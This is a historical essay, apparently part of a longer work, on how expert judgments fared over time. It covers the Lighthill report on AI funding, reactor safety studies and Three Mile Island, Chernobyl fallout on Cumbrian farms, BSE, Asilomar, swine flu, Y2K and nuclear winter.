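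Michie defended Edinburgh's work and asked for more money for computers. In the 1980s he was still complaining that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. His Edinburgh colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill because he valued AI mainly as a way to understand the human mind. In his reply, he coined the name "cognitive science" for that work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, also broadly agreed with Lighthill. The council therefore heard experts on both sides, including critics within the field.

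Lighthill and Sutherland were partly answering different questions. A field's failed predictions are good evidence about how far to believe its next ones, which matters to a funder reading a grant application full of predictions, but poor evidence about the scientific value of the work already done. Lighthill conceded that it might be fairer to judge robotics by its achievements than by early expectations, but thought the comparison with those expectations justified because some researchers were still making wild predictions in 1972.

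### Did one report end the funding?

In the traditional account, Lighthill's report brought on the first "AI winter", a period when the field lost funding and confidence. Bundy (2019), who arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, writes in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* that Lighthill's report led to drastic cuts in Britain and across the world.

The British half of the story is fairly well supported. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and the council made no new attempt at a major AI programme until 1982. But it is less clear that the report caused the council to lose confidence. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill some initial direction. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that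 the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the officials had decided to withdraw the money before they read the report, which gave them a respectable reason for doing so.

Edinburgh also had troubles of its own. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had co-founded the department and handled much of its administration, left in 1970. The remaining researchers quarrelled over who should take on that work and who could use the computers, until the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. Lighthill, who was hardly a neutral judge, later claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

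The evidence for a worldwide effect is much weaker. In 1973 the US Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had been the main funder of AI, so the American laboratories would have had to justify their work in new ways even if Lighthill had written nothing. Haigh also found that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, faster than the society as a whole.

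Membership figures measure interest, though, and a researcher can stay interested after losing a grant. Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered, and their members wrote most of the memoirs. His figures also don't show what happened in Britain, but they make it hard to believe that the whole field shrank in the 1970s. In Communications of the ACM, he places the real AI winter after a government-funded boom in expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) collapsed at the end of the 1980s.

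Some researchers connect the two periods. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that American funding cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to be felt, because agencies let approved projects finish. That would make the slump of the 1980s partly a delayed effect of decisions from Lighthill's time, and it would explain why membership kept rising in between. The delay also makes it harder to tell which broken promise prompted a given cut.

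### How a verdict travels

In both cases, a funder became worried about cost and asked people outside the funded projects to report. The reviewers compared what researchers had promised with what they had produced, and their findings were simple enough for others to repeat. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking AI's promises since 1965, but Lighthill wrote for the people who decided on grants.

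Lam (1990), a former civil servant, recalls in *Lighthill 17 years on* serving on a government research board and a jury during the same period. Members of both were honest and well-meaning, but often had no idea what to think and were grateful to anyone who expressed a strong view. Lam suspects that the Lighthill report tipped committees against AI by offering such a view, and that its effect was strongest on the great majority who had never read it. Lighthill had declined to write a summary because he thought the report valuable only to people who read it all, but most people heard it summarised anyway as saying that AI had failed.

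This also explains why neighbouring work suffered. Lighthill approved of categories A and C, and ALPAC had praised translation research for its contribution to linguistics, but someone who knows only that "AI" or "machine translation" failed can't make those distinctions. The researchers had helped to create the problem. Haigh, drawing on Agar, observes that the broad label let them present narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence, but also exposed all of them to an attack on the general claim.

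AI was especially vulnerable to a loss of credibility because it depended on a handful of government sponsors and for decades produced little that a company could sell. A field with many funders can survive losing the confidence of one of them.

### When the machines began to translate

One of ALPAC's four samples of poor output probably came from a prototype by Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project. Toma's later system, Systran, was translating official documents for the European Commission when Lam wrote in 1990. It conveyed the meaning reasonably well, though it once turned "satellite channel" into the French name for the English Channel, and people still had to edit the results. ALPAC had defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing, and by that standard its pessimism was still largely justified in 1990. Systran was nevertheless useful to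 the Commission, which was content to edit the output.

British AI recovered under a new name, though no one had first shown that Lighthill was wrong. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation programme to build intelligent computers, and Lam thinks this competition did most to bring AI back into favour in Britain. The government's Alvey programme funded the work as "intelligent knowledge-based systems". This narrower description fitted what Lighthill had praised, since such programs depended on human knowledge of particular subjects. But the large promises returned too. By late 1988 the people running the Japanese project were admitting that most of its goals would take far longer than planned, and Lam wondered whether AI was still offering too much "jam tomorrow".

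Researchers also gave up credit for some of their successes. According to Wilson, Hendler complained that they "disowned" expert systems once these succeeded in industry and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Lam similarly noticed that few people thought of programs that read printed text as AI, though these were on sale by 1990. Wilson advises language researchers to remind journalists of such successes, including spam filters and early search engines, partly because they show how long research results take to become useful.

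Shared tests gave funders a better basis for judging a system than a researcher's word or a hand-picked demonstration like that of 1954. ALPAC had asked for practical ways to evaluate translations, and Carroll's study influenced many later evaluations. From the mid-1980s ARPA, by then called DARPA, funded speech recognition on the condition that every group ran its system on the same data and let a government standards agency score the results. In 2002 researchers at IBM published BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words in a machine's translation also appear in human translations of the same text. The measure is crude, but it takes so little computation that researchers could tell within minutes whether a change had helped.

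Researchers also finally fulfilled their promises with a different technology from the one they had been promoting. Pieraccini, a veteran of speech research, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and went on saying so every year for decades. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". ALPAC and Lighthill were therefore mostly right about the methods they reviewed, which relied on hand-written rules, but their readers remembered them as having judged the goal itself.

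Neither ALPAC nor Lighthill seems to have lost much standing over what they got wrong. In 1996 Hutchins found people still repeating the failure of machine translation as an indisputable fact, years after the European Commission had started using it. Lighthill told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". Lam checked his forecasts one by one and thought they had probably been right more often than wrong, though not on machine translation. Lighthill had also refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so his doubts about general-purpose programs applied only until then, and they lasted longer only because other people kept quoting them. He died in 1998, long before a single program could translate Russian, play chess and answer questions about both.

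## Reassurances that failed: reactor safety, fallout and mad cow disease

Machine translation and AI researchers disappointed the agencies that funded them. Experts who wrongly play down a danger also harm people who never asked for their advice, such as those who live near a reactor or eat beef.

### A study to settle the argument about reactors

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised that to perhaps 45,000, and the AEC kept it private until a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. Officials were sure that such accidents were extremely unlikely, but they had no credible figure for the probability. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the agency's general manager hoped a new study would "bury" the 1957 one.

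In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Congress had by then replaced the AEC with separate agencies, so the NRC published the final version, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number.

No commercial reactor of the type Rasmussen studied had melted down, so his team calculated the odds from the failure rates of parts. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards through everything that could cause it, joining the causes with "and" or "or". Suppose either of two pumps can cool the reactor, and each fails one time in 100. Cooling stops only if both fail, which happens one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. If both pumps also depend on one power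 line that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing cooling rises to about 11 in 10,000, almost entirely because of the shared line. An event tree starts with an event such as a burst pipe and works forwards through the success or failure of each safety system. Rasmussen's team combined the two methods, an approach now called probabilistic risk assessment.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, about fifty times the one-in-a-million chance regulators had long assumed. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, while the study found that most of the risk came from small leaks of cooling water, human error and single faults that disable several systems at once. But it also found that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant.

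### The summary that the public read

The public heard much more about the limited harm than about the higher odds of a meltdown. The executive summary grew out of an idea of James Ramey, an AEC commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, who wanted to compare reactors with familiar dangers. Its readers found estimates like these for the United States:

| Cause | Accident killing 100 or more | Accident killing 1,000 or more |
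|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Aeroplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a million years |
| 100 nuclear reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a million years |

People remembered the study for its meteorite comparison. In January 1979 the presenter Jim Lehrer told viewers of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the study had found a "serious nuclear accident" about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. The comparison applied only to an accident killing 1,000 people. The study put the chance of a core melt somewhere among 100 reactors at one in 200 a year, 5,000 times the chance of an accident that deadly.

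The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but mentioned this only in the notes under the summary's charts. The text and the main risk table gave single figures, such as one chance in five billion a year that a reactor accident would kill a person living nearby.

The charts also counted only people who died soon after an accident. By the study's own figures, an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted thirty years. Reviewers of the draft had often asked the team to label the charts "early fatalities", but the team explained the limit in a footnote instead.

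### The Lewis review and the NRC's retreat

Supporters of nuclear power soon used the study in Congress to defend a law that limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. Representative Morris Udall, whose committee oversaw the NRC, thought supporters were giving it too much weight and asked for a review. The NRC chose Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to lead a group that included both critics and defenders of the study.

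Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study's team had understated the uncertainty, because it had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt inadequately with faults that disable several systems at once. But they called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

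Lewis and colleagues thought the executive summary described the study poorly and had a "generally soothing tone". They also found that outside experts had been unable to check the work properly. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and they found its calculations hard to follow. They described a "siege mentality" towards critics among some of the NRC's staff.

In 1975 the NRC's press release called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commission stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of its method. It told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study and to find out which licensing decisions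 had relied on the study's figures.

Udall praised the NRC on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report for beginning to act as an impartial referee. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had published its own critique, said the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe had been "demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, answered that reactor safety depended on engineering standards that predated the study. Lewis said Americans were "not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were".

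The commission had tried to reject the summary while keeping the method, but its staff mostly noticed the rejection. Tom Murley, who later ran the office that regulates reactors, recalled a "chilling effect", according to Wellock's short NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study*.

The NRC now needed another way to explain why it licensed reactors. In *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, a memo to his fellow commissioners, Gilinsky (1979) proposed a public statement that would rely heavily on the safety record. *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979), given on 26 February, cited about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation. That was too little experience to rule out frequent accidents. If serious accidents happened once in every 150 reactor-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 440, and the 72 plants then operating would have one about every two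 years.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed, because a control room light showed only that it had received the signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared that the system was filling up with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and later inspections found that about half the core had melted.

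The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone. It also criticised the NRC for not systematically using the Reactor Safety Study, which had shown that small leaks were much more likely than large pipe breaks and could be just as serious. The commission calculated from the study's figures that the country should have expected an accident like this one within the 400 reactor-years it had already accumulated.

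Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC gave little priority to small leaks and human error. But they also suspected that the study underrated how much operators would help in an emergency, and admitted they had no figures to support this. An NRC safety director told the President's commission that regulators had generally thought of the operator as "a force for good".

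The accident supported the study's list of dangers more clearly than its numbers. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years was about 2%. If the true rate were five times higher, the chance would have been about 10%, and one accident can't show which rate was right. The study's claim that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant held up, since the President's commission expected no detectable extra cancers. But the study's estimates of property damage left out the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity, which made up most of the $1 billion to $1.9 billion that the commission expected the accident to cost.

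The risk analysts regained their influence because they had identified the right dangers before the accident. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered their method important for licensing, new designs and inspections, and the NRC says it now plays a major role in regulation. Wellock argues that the method did better once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. The NRC, which had approved the reassuring summary, fared worse. Critics such as Kendall gained a public hearing, and after the accident a presidential panel told the NRC to change its attitudes. Public support for nuclear power had been falling throughout the 1970s, so neither the summary nor its withdrawal can explain the whole decline.

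### Three weeks in Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Government scientists said the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and scientists confidently told farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. On 24 July the government extended it indefinitely. The restrictions eventually covered 9,800 farms across the United Kingdom, and Griffiths (2012), the Welsh health minister, reported that 335 of them were still restricted in March 2012. The last restrictions ended that June, after 26 years.

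The three-week forecast was calculated correctly but rested on a wrong assumption about the soil. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that lambs excrete half the caesium in their bodies about every 12 days. Tests in May had found radioactivity of 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb, above the limit of 1,000. On clean grass that would fall to about 450 in three weeks. The scientists assumed that the soil would bind the caesium and new grass would be clean, as happens in lowland clay. Upland soil is mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating it.

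*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on long interviews with the farmers to describe what they noticed and the scientists missed. Advisers told farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but the farmers knew there was so little of it that, as one put it, the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would stop grass from absorbing caesium, farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Farmers also watched the radiation tests, and one recalled that 13 or 14 sheep in a batch failed the first test but only three failed the second.

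The farmers also doubted the scientists about where the caesium came from. The most persistently contaminated area lay close to the Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957 that the authorities had been secretive about. Scientists said the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. The admission showed that the scientists had again claimed too much certainty, though it did not prove many farmers' belief that Sellafield was the main cause.

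The scientists lost people's trust because they had stated their forecast without qualification and never admitted that they had been wrong, not because they chose the wrong soil model. Farmers who followed the advice to hold on to their lambs also lost money, because they missed the period in which they could sell them and claim compensation. According to Nisbet, officials assumed that lay people couldn't cope with uncertainty. The later experiments with numerical ranges contradict that assumption, and hill farmers in particular dealt with uncertainty all the time.

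Farmers who lost trust in MAFF turned to the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose scientists lived in the area and spoke plainly about what they didn't know. They also turned to their union, local auctioneers and the ministry's own local officials. Wynne's interviews can't show how common each opinion was. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of later work modelled on his, called it unsurprising that local people were suspicious of experts. But general suspicion wouldn't explain why the same farmers trusted one group of scientists and not another.

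### British beef

MAFF was also responsible for beef. In November 1986 vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1989 a group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans "remote", largely because people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for two centuries without apparent harm. They added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers went on telling the public beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras.

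On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Nisbet puts the eventual death toll at 178, about one Briton in 325,000, so the risk to any one person who ate beef turned out to be small. But Southwood's group had thought BSE was unlikely to infect people at all, and in 1996 nobody could rule out many thousands of deaths.

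A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Officials had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction, but the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. For years, officials had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were established science and left out its warning. The reassurance also weakened the 1989 ban on cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal in human food. The government didn't explain the possible danger to the people who had to enforce the ban, and they often enforced it badly.

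The assumption about scrapie was a reasonable guess at the time. According to the inquiry, the government lost trust because people who had heard for years that beef was safe felt betrayed when they learned that it might have killed someone. It was easier to suspect a motive because MAFF represented farmers and the food industry as well as protecting consumers, much as the AEC had both promoted and regulated reactors. Three weeks after the announcement, Wynne (1996) attacked the ministries' closeness to industry and their lack of faith in the public's reason in *Patronising Joe Public*.

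In April 2000 a new Food Standards Agency, which answers to health ministers, took over responsibility for food safety from MAFF, and in 2001 the government abolished MAFF. The agency opened six months before the Phillips inquiry reported, so the inquiry's findings explain why MAFF lost its influence but didn't cause the loss.

The agency also inherited the sheep restrictions. In 2010 and 2011 it tested the remaining flocks and calculated that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well below the reference level of 1 millisievert. It published the assessment, asked for evidence against it and met farmers before ending the controls. It received no complaints from consumers. Nisbet writes that officials were right to adopt the limit in 1986 but then kept it for decades without questioning it. She reports that the farmers never regained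 their trust in central government.

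## Warnings that did not come true: gene splicing, swine flu, the year 2000 and nuclear winter

MAFF lost its influence because its reassurances failed, but false alarms can also do damage. Between 1974 and 1999, American scientists and officials gave four famous warnings that now look like false alarms. The consequences ranged from almost none to the loss of an agency director's job.

### Recombinant DNA

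In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory worked with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is grown in laboratories everywhere. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for resistance to an antibiotic into *E. coli*.

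The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and those that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause could end once scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year. Many researchers protested, but all of them complied.

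The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The participants debated each section of a draft statement, then voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed if laboratories contained the organisms.

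In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, turned this principle into guidelines. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and exit showers (P4), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Good physical containment made an accidental release unlikely, and if a billion such bacteria did escape, about ten would survive.

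The guidelines included a procedure for amending them, and the NIH used it repeatedly. Within a few years researchers had found the dangers minimal. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history published in 2025, describes a December 1978 revision that put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted special precautions. Over the following years the NIH exempted whole classes of experiments and handed much of the reviewing to local bodies. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the NIH's advisory committee was running short of work, and it soon began reviewing gene transfer into humans. The biologists had overestimated the danger, but nobody had to announce the mistake because each relaxation looked like a planned step.

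Biologists also kept most of their authority over their own work. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate it, but none passed, partly because the guidelines were working, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains. The Boston area did pass local rules, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) shows that they helped the biotechnology industry there grow. The National Library of Medicine's account is therefore wrong to say that no state or local controls became law.

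Critics object that the biologists kept this authority by narrowing the question. In the early 1970s, scientists and ethicists had been arguing about how far anyone should go in altering human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, finds that after Asilomar the argument moved to escaped microbes and the regulation of laboratories. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a citizen from Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists themselves had called for a public discussion of the moral questions, but the organisers invited mainly people who did the research or could assess its hazards. Berg later wrote, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The use of the technique in biological weapons also received little attention, which *The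 Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* connects with the absence of the biologist Matthew Meselson.

These critics have a good case about the conference itself, but the organisers didn't control what followed. The press covered the issue widely, and legislators debated it for years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, made the opposite complaint. He came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation.

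### Swine flu

In February 1976 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu virus in samples from four army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no natural protection against it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, so it was passing from person to person. Investigators looked for similar spread elsewhere in the world and found none.

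The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March 1976. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the health secretary, reconstructs from interviews what the committee members thought and how the message changed on its way to the public.

| Date in 1976 | Who | How likely they thought or said it was |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, privately | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
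| 13 March | David Sencer, the CDC's director, in a memo | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to reporters | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |

The committee members never told each other their odds of a pandemic, which they regarded as personal judgement and therefore unscientific. When Mathews asked for the probability, an official answered "unknown". Mathews took this to mean more than zero and thought that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the chance had been only 2% or 5%. The estimates also mixed the chance of a pandemic with the chance that it would be severe. Few members expected a disease as deadly as that of 1918. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and 2% of pandemics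 were that severe, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500.

Even a low chance of a swine flu pandemic could have justified vaccination. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. By the cost-loss ratio, this was worth spending at a 2% chance of a pandemic if vaccination would prevent at least $6.75 billion of harm, and at a 20% chance if it would prevent at least $675 million. A repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have cost far more than either amount. But the calculation leaves out any harm from the vaccine.

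Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for tying the decision to order vaccine to the decision to inject it. The government had about two weeks to place the order, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to lose their egg supply. It could have decided later whether to vaccinate people. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to immunise everybody and store the vaccine instead, and got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because the vaccine takes two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread the flu across the country before anyone was protected.

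Ford asked a group of leading scientists for a show of hands on the swine flu vaccination programme, and every hand went up. He offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody came, though one participant later regretted staying silent. He then announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. Some journalists concluded that the plan was political, because Ford was in the middle of a primary campaign and scientists inside the CDC were telling CBS News that it was unjustified. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign of political motives. They blame several sincere people who each saw the programme as a chance to advance preventive medicine.

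Vaccinations started on 1 October, after Congress agreed to protect the manufacturers from lawsuits. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official then explained that among people aged 70 to 74, ten to twelve in every 100,000 die on any given day. The agency had expected such coincidences but hadn't warned people, partly for fear of discouraging them from getting vaccinated.

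In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. According to CDC data, the risk of the syndrome after vaccination was about one in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of death was one in two million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of 7.6 times the usual risk, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. At that rate, there were about 400 extra cases among the 40 million or more people vaccinated. Doctors would readily have accepted this risk in a pandemic, but that autumn the country had only one case of swine flu that nobody could trace directly to pigs, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme.

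In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, replaced Sencer. Califano's staff thought Sencer had run the CDC for too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. The news leaked while Sencer was attending a public meeting on the vaccine, and many in the profession believed Califano had fired him on the spot. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted, and that it had "lost its innocence". A year later some senators scoffed at a new flu proposal "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

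The agency kept more policy influence than this mockery suggests. Califano chose Sencer's assistant director to succeed Sencer, and in 1978 asked Congress to pay for annual flu vaccination of people at high risk, which flu specialists had long wanted.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend their handling of the programme, which Millar had run at the CDC. They argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was little compared with the cost of a pandemic. They regret the president's press conference, which made a health measure look political. They also write that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918. Sencer's own memo hardly supports this, since the second fact it listed was the virus's relationship to the 1918 strain, which had killed 450,000 Americans. Their argument about cost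 justifies making the vaccine, but it is a weaker defence of injecting 40 million people after eight months without a second outbreak.

### The year 2000

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read the year 2000 as 1900. Many engineers and officials warned that power, banking and transport could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates of worldwide spending ran from $320 billion to $500 billion.

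In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was fairly confident about the United States but had "far less confidence in the international arena". That September, the committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, and thought breakdowns there might cause shortages and a mild economic downturn in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

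Hundreds of faults occurred. Some credit card companies billed people twice, an American spy satellite system partly failed, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Engineers fixed most faults quickly, and there was no serious disruption anywhere, even in the countries the committee had worried about.

Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person on repairs than the United States and came through about as well, which raises doubt about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), calls this "somewhat surprising" and offers four explanations. Americans had known little about how far other countries depended on computers or how well they had prepared. Some countries did a great deal of work in the last two months, using methods others had already tested, or set their clocks back. Multinational companies had repaired their own foreign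 sites and pushed their hosts to do the same. Where repairs came too late, staff stood by to run equipment by hand.

Faults abroad also went unreported. Official reports from 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many there. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said people had been embarrassed. Embarrassed officials could hide a faulty billing system but hardly a national power failure, so the comparison is still good evidence that forecasts of widespread collapse abroad were too pessimistic. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened in the United States without repairs, because American systems were more numerous and more closely connected.

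The committee, which had helped to lead the effort, judged that the spending had been necessary. Bruce McConnell, who had also helped to lead it as director of the international coordination centre set up under the United Nations, agreed and said that the work had "averted that crisis", according to USINFO (2000).

One part of the year 2000 warning can be checked without guessing what would have happened if no one had prepared. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and medical devices, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%. The experts had overestimated the failure rate by a factor of at least 2,000, and their own testing showed this before the deadline.

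Even someone who thought the danger exaggerated could see some return on the money. Many organisations used it to replace old equipment they would have had to replace anyway, and some listed their computer systems for the first time.

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight smoke would block if a nuclear war burned a million square kilometres of forest. According to a 1985 article in Physics Today, they suggested that burning cities and oil stores might make even more smoke. Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, so the ground below grows dark and cold. The sunlight also heats the smoke, which can lift it above the level where rain would wash it out.

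Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, used models built for volcanic eruptions to calculate that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a war fought with several thousand megatons of explosives. They called their results "necessarily imprecise", since nobody knew what would burn or how the war would go, and their model left out the warmth of the oceans. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes how the best known of the five, the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, soon drew on the results to urge the superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that might set off such a winter.

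The warning started a fierce debate that lasted the rest of the decade, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024). Other scientists used three-dimensional models that included the oceans and found milder cooling. In 1990 the five authors lowered their own estimates. The New York Times reported this under the headline *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990), which made an ordinary scientific correction sound like a retreat.

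The following year, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned publicly that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage harvests across southern Asia. The smoke made midday as dark as night near the fires and cooled the Gulf region, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain removed it, and it did not damage Asia's harvests. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

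The Kuwait fires tested one step of the theory, the lifting of the smoke, but the wells burned separately in a desert, while the theory concerns whole cities burning at once. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did rise as predicted, climbing from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the sun heated it.

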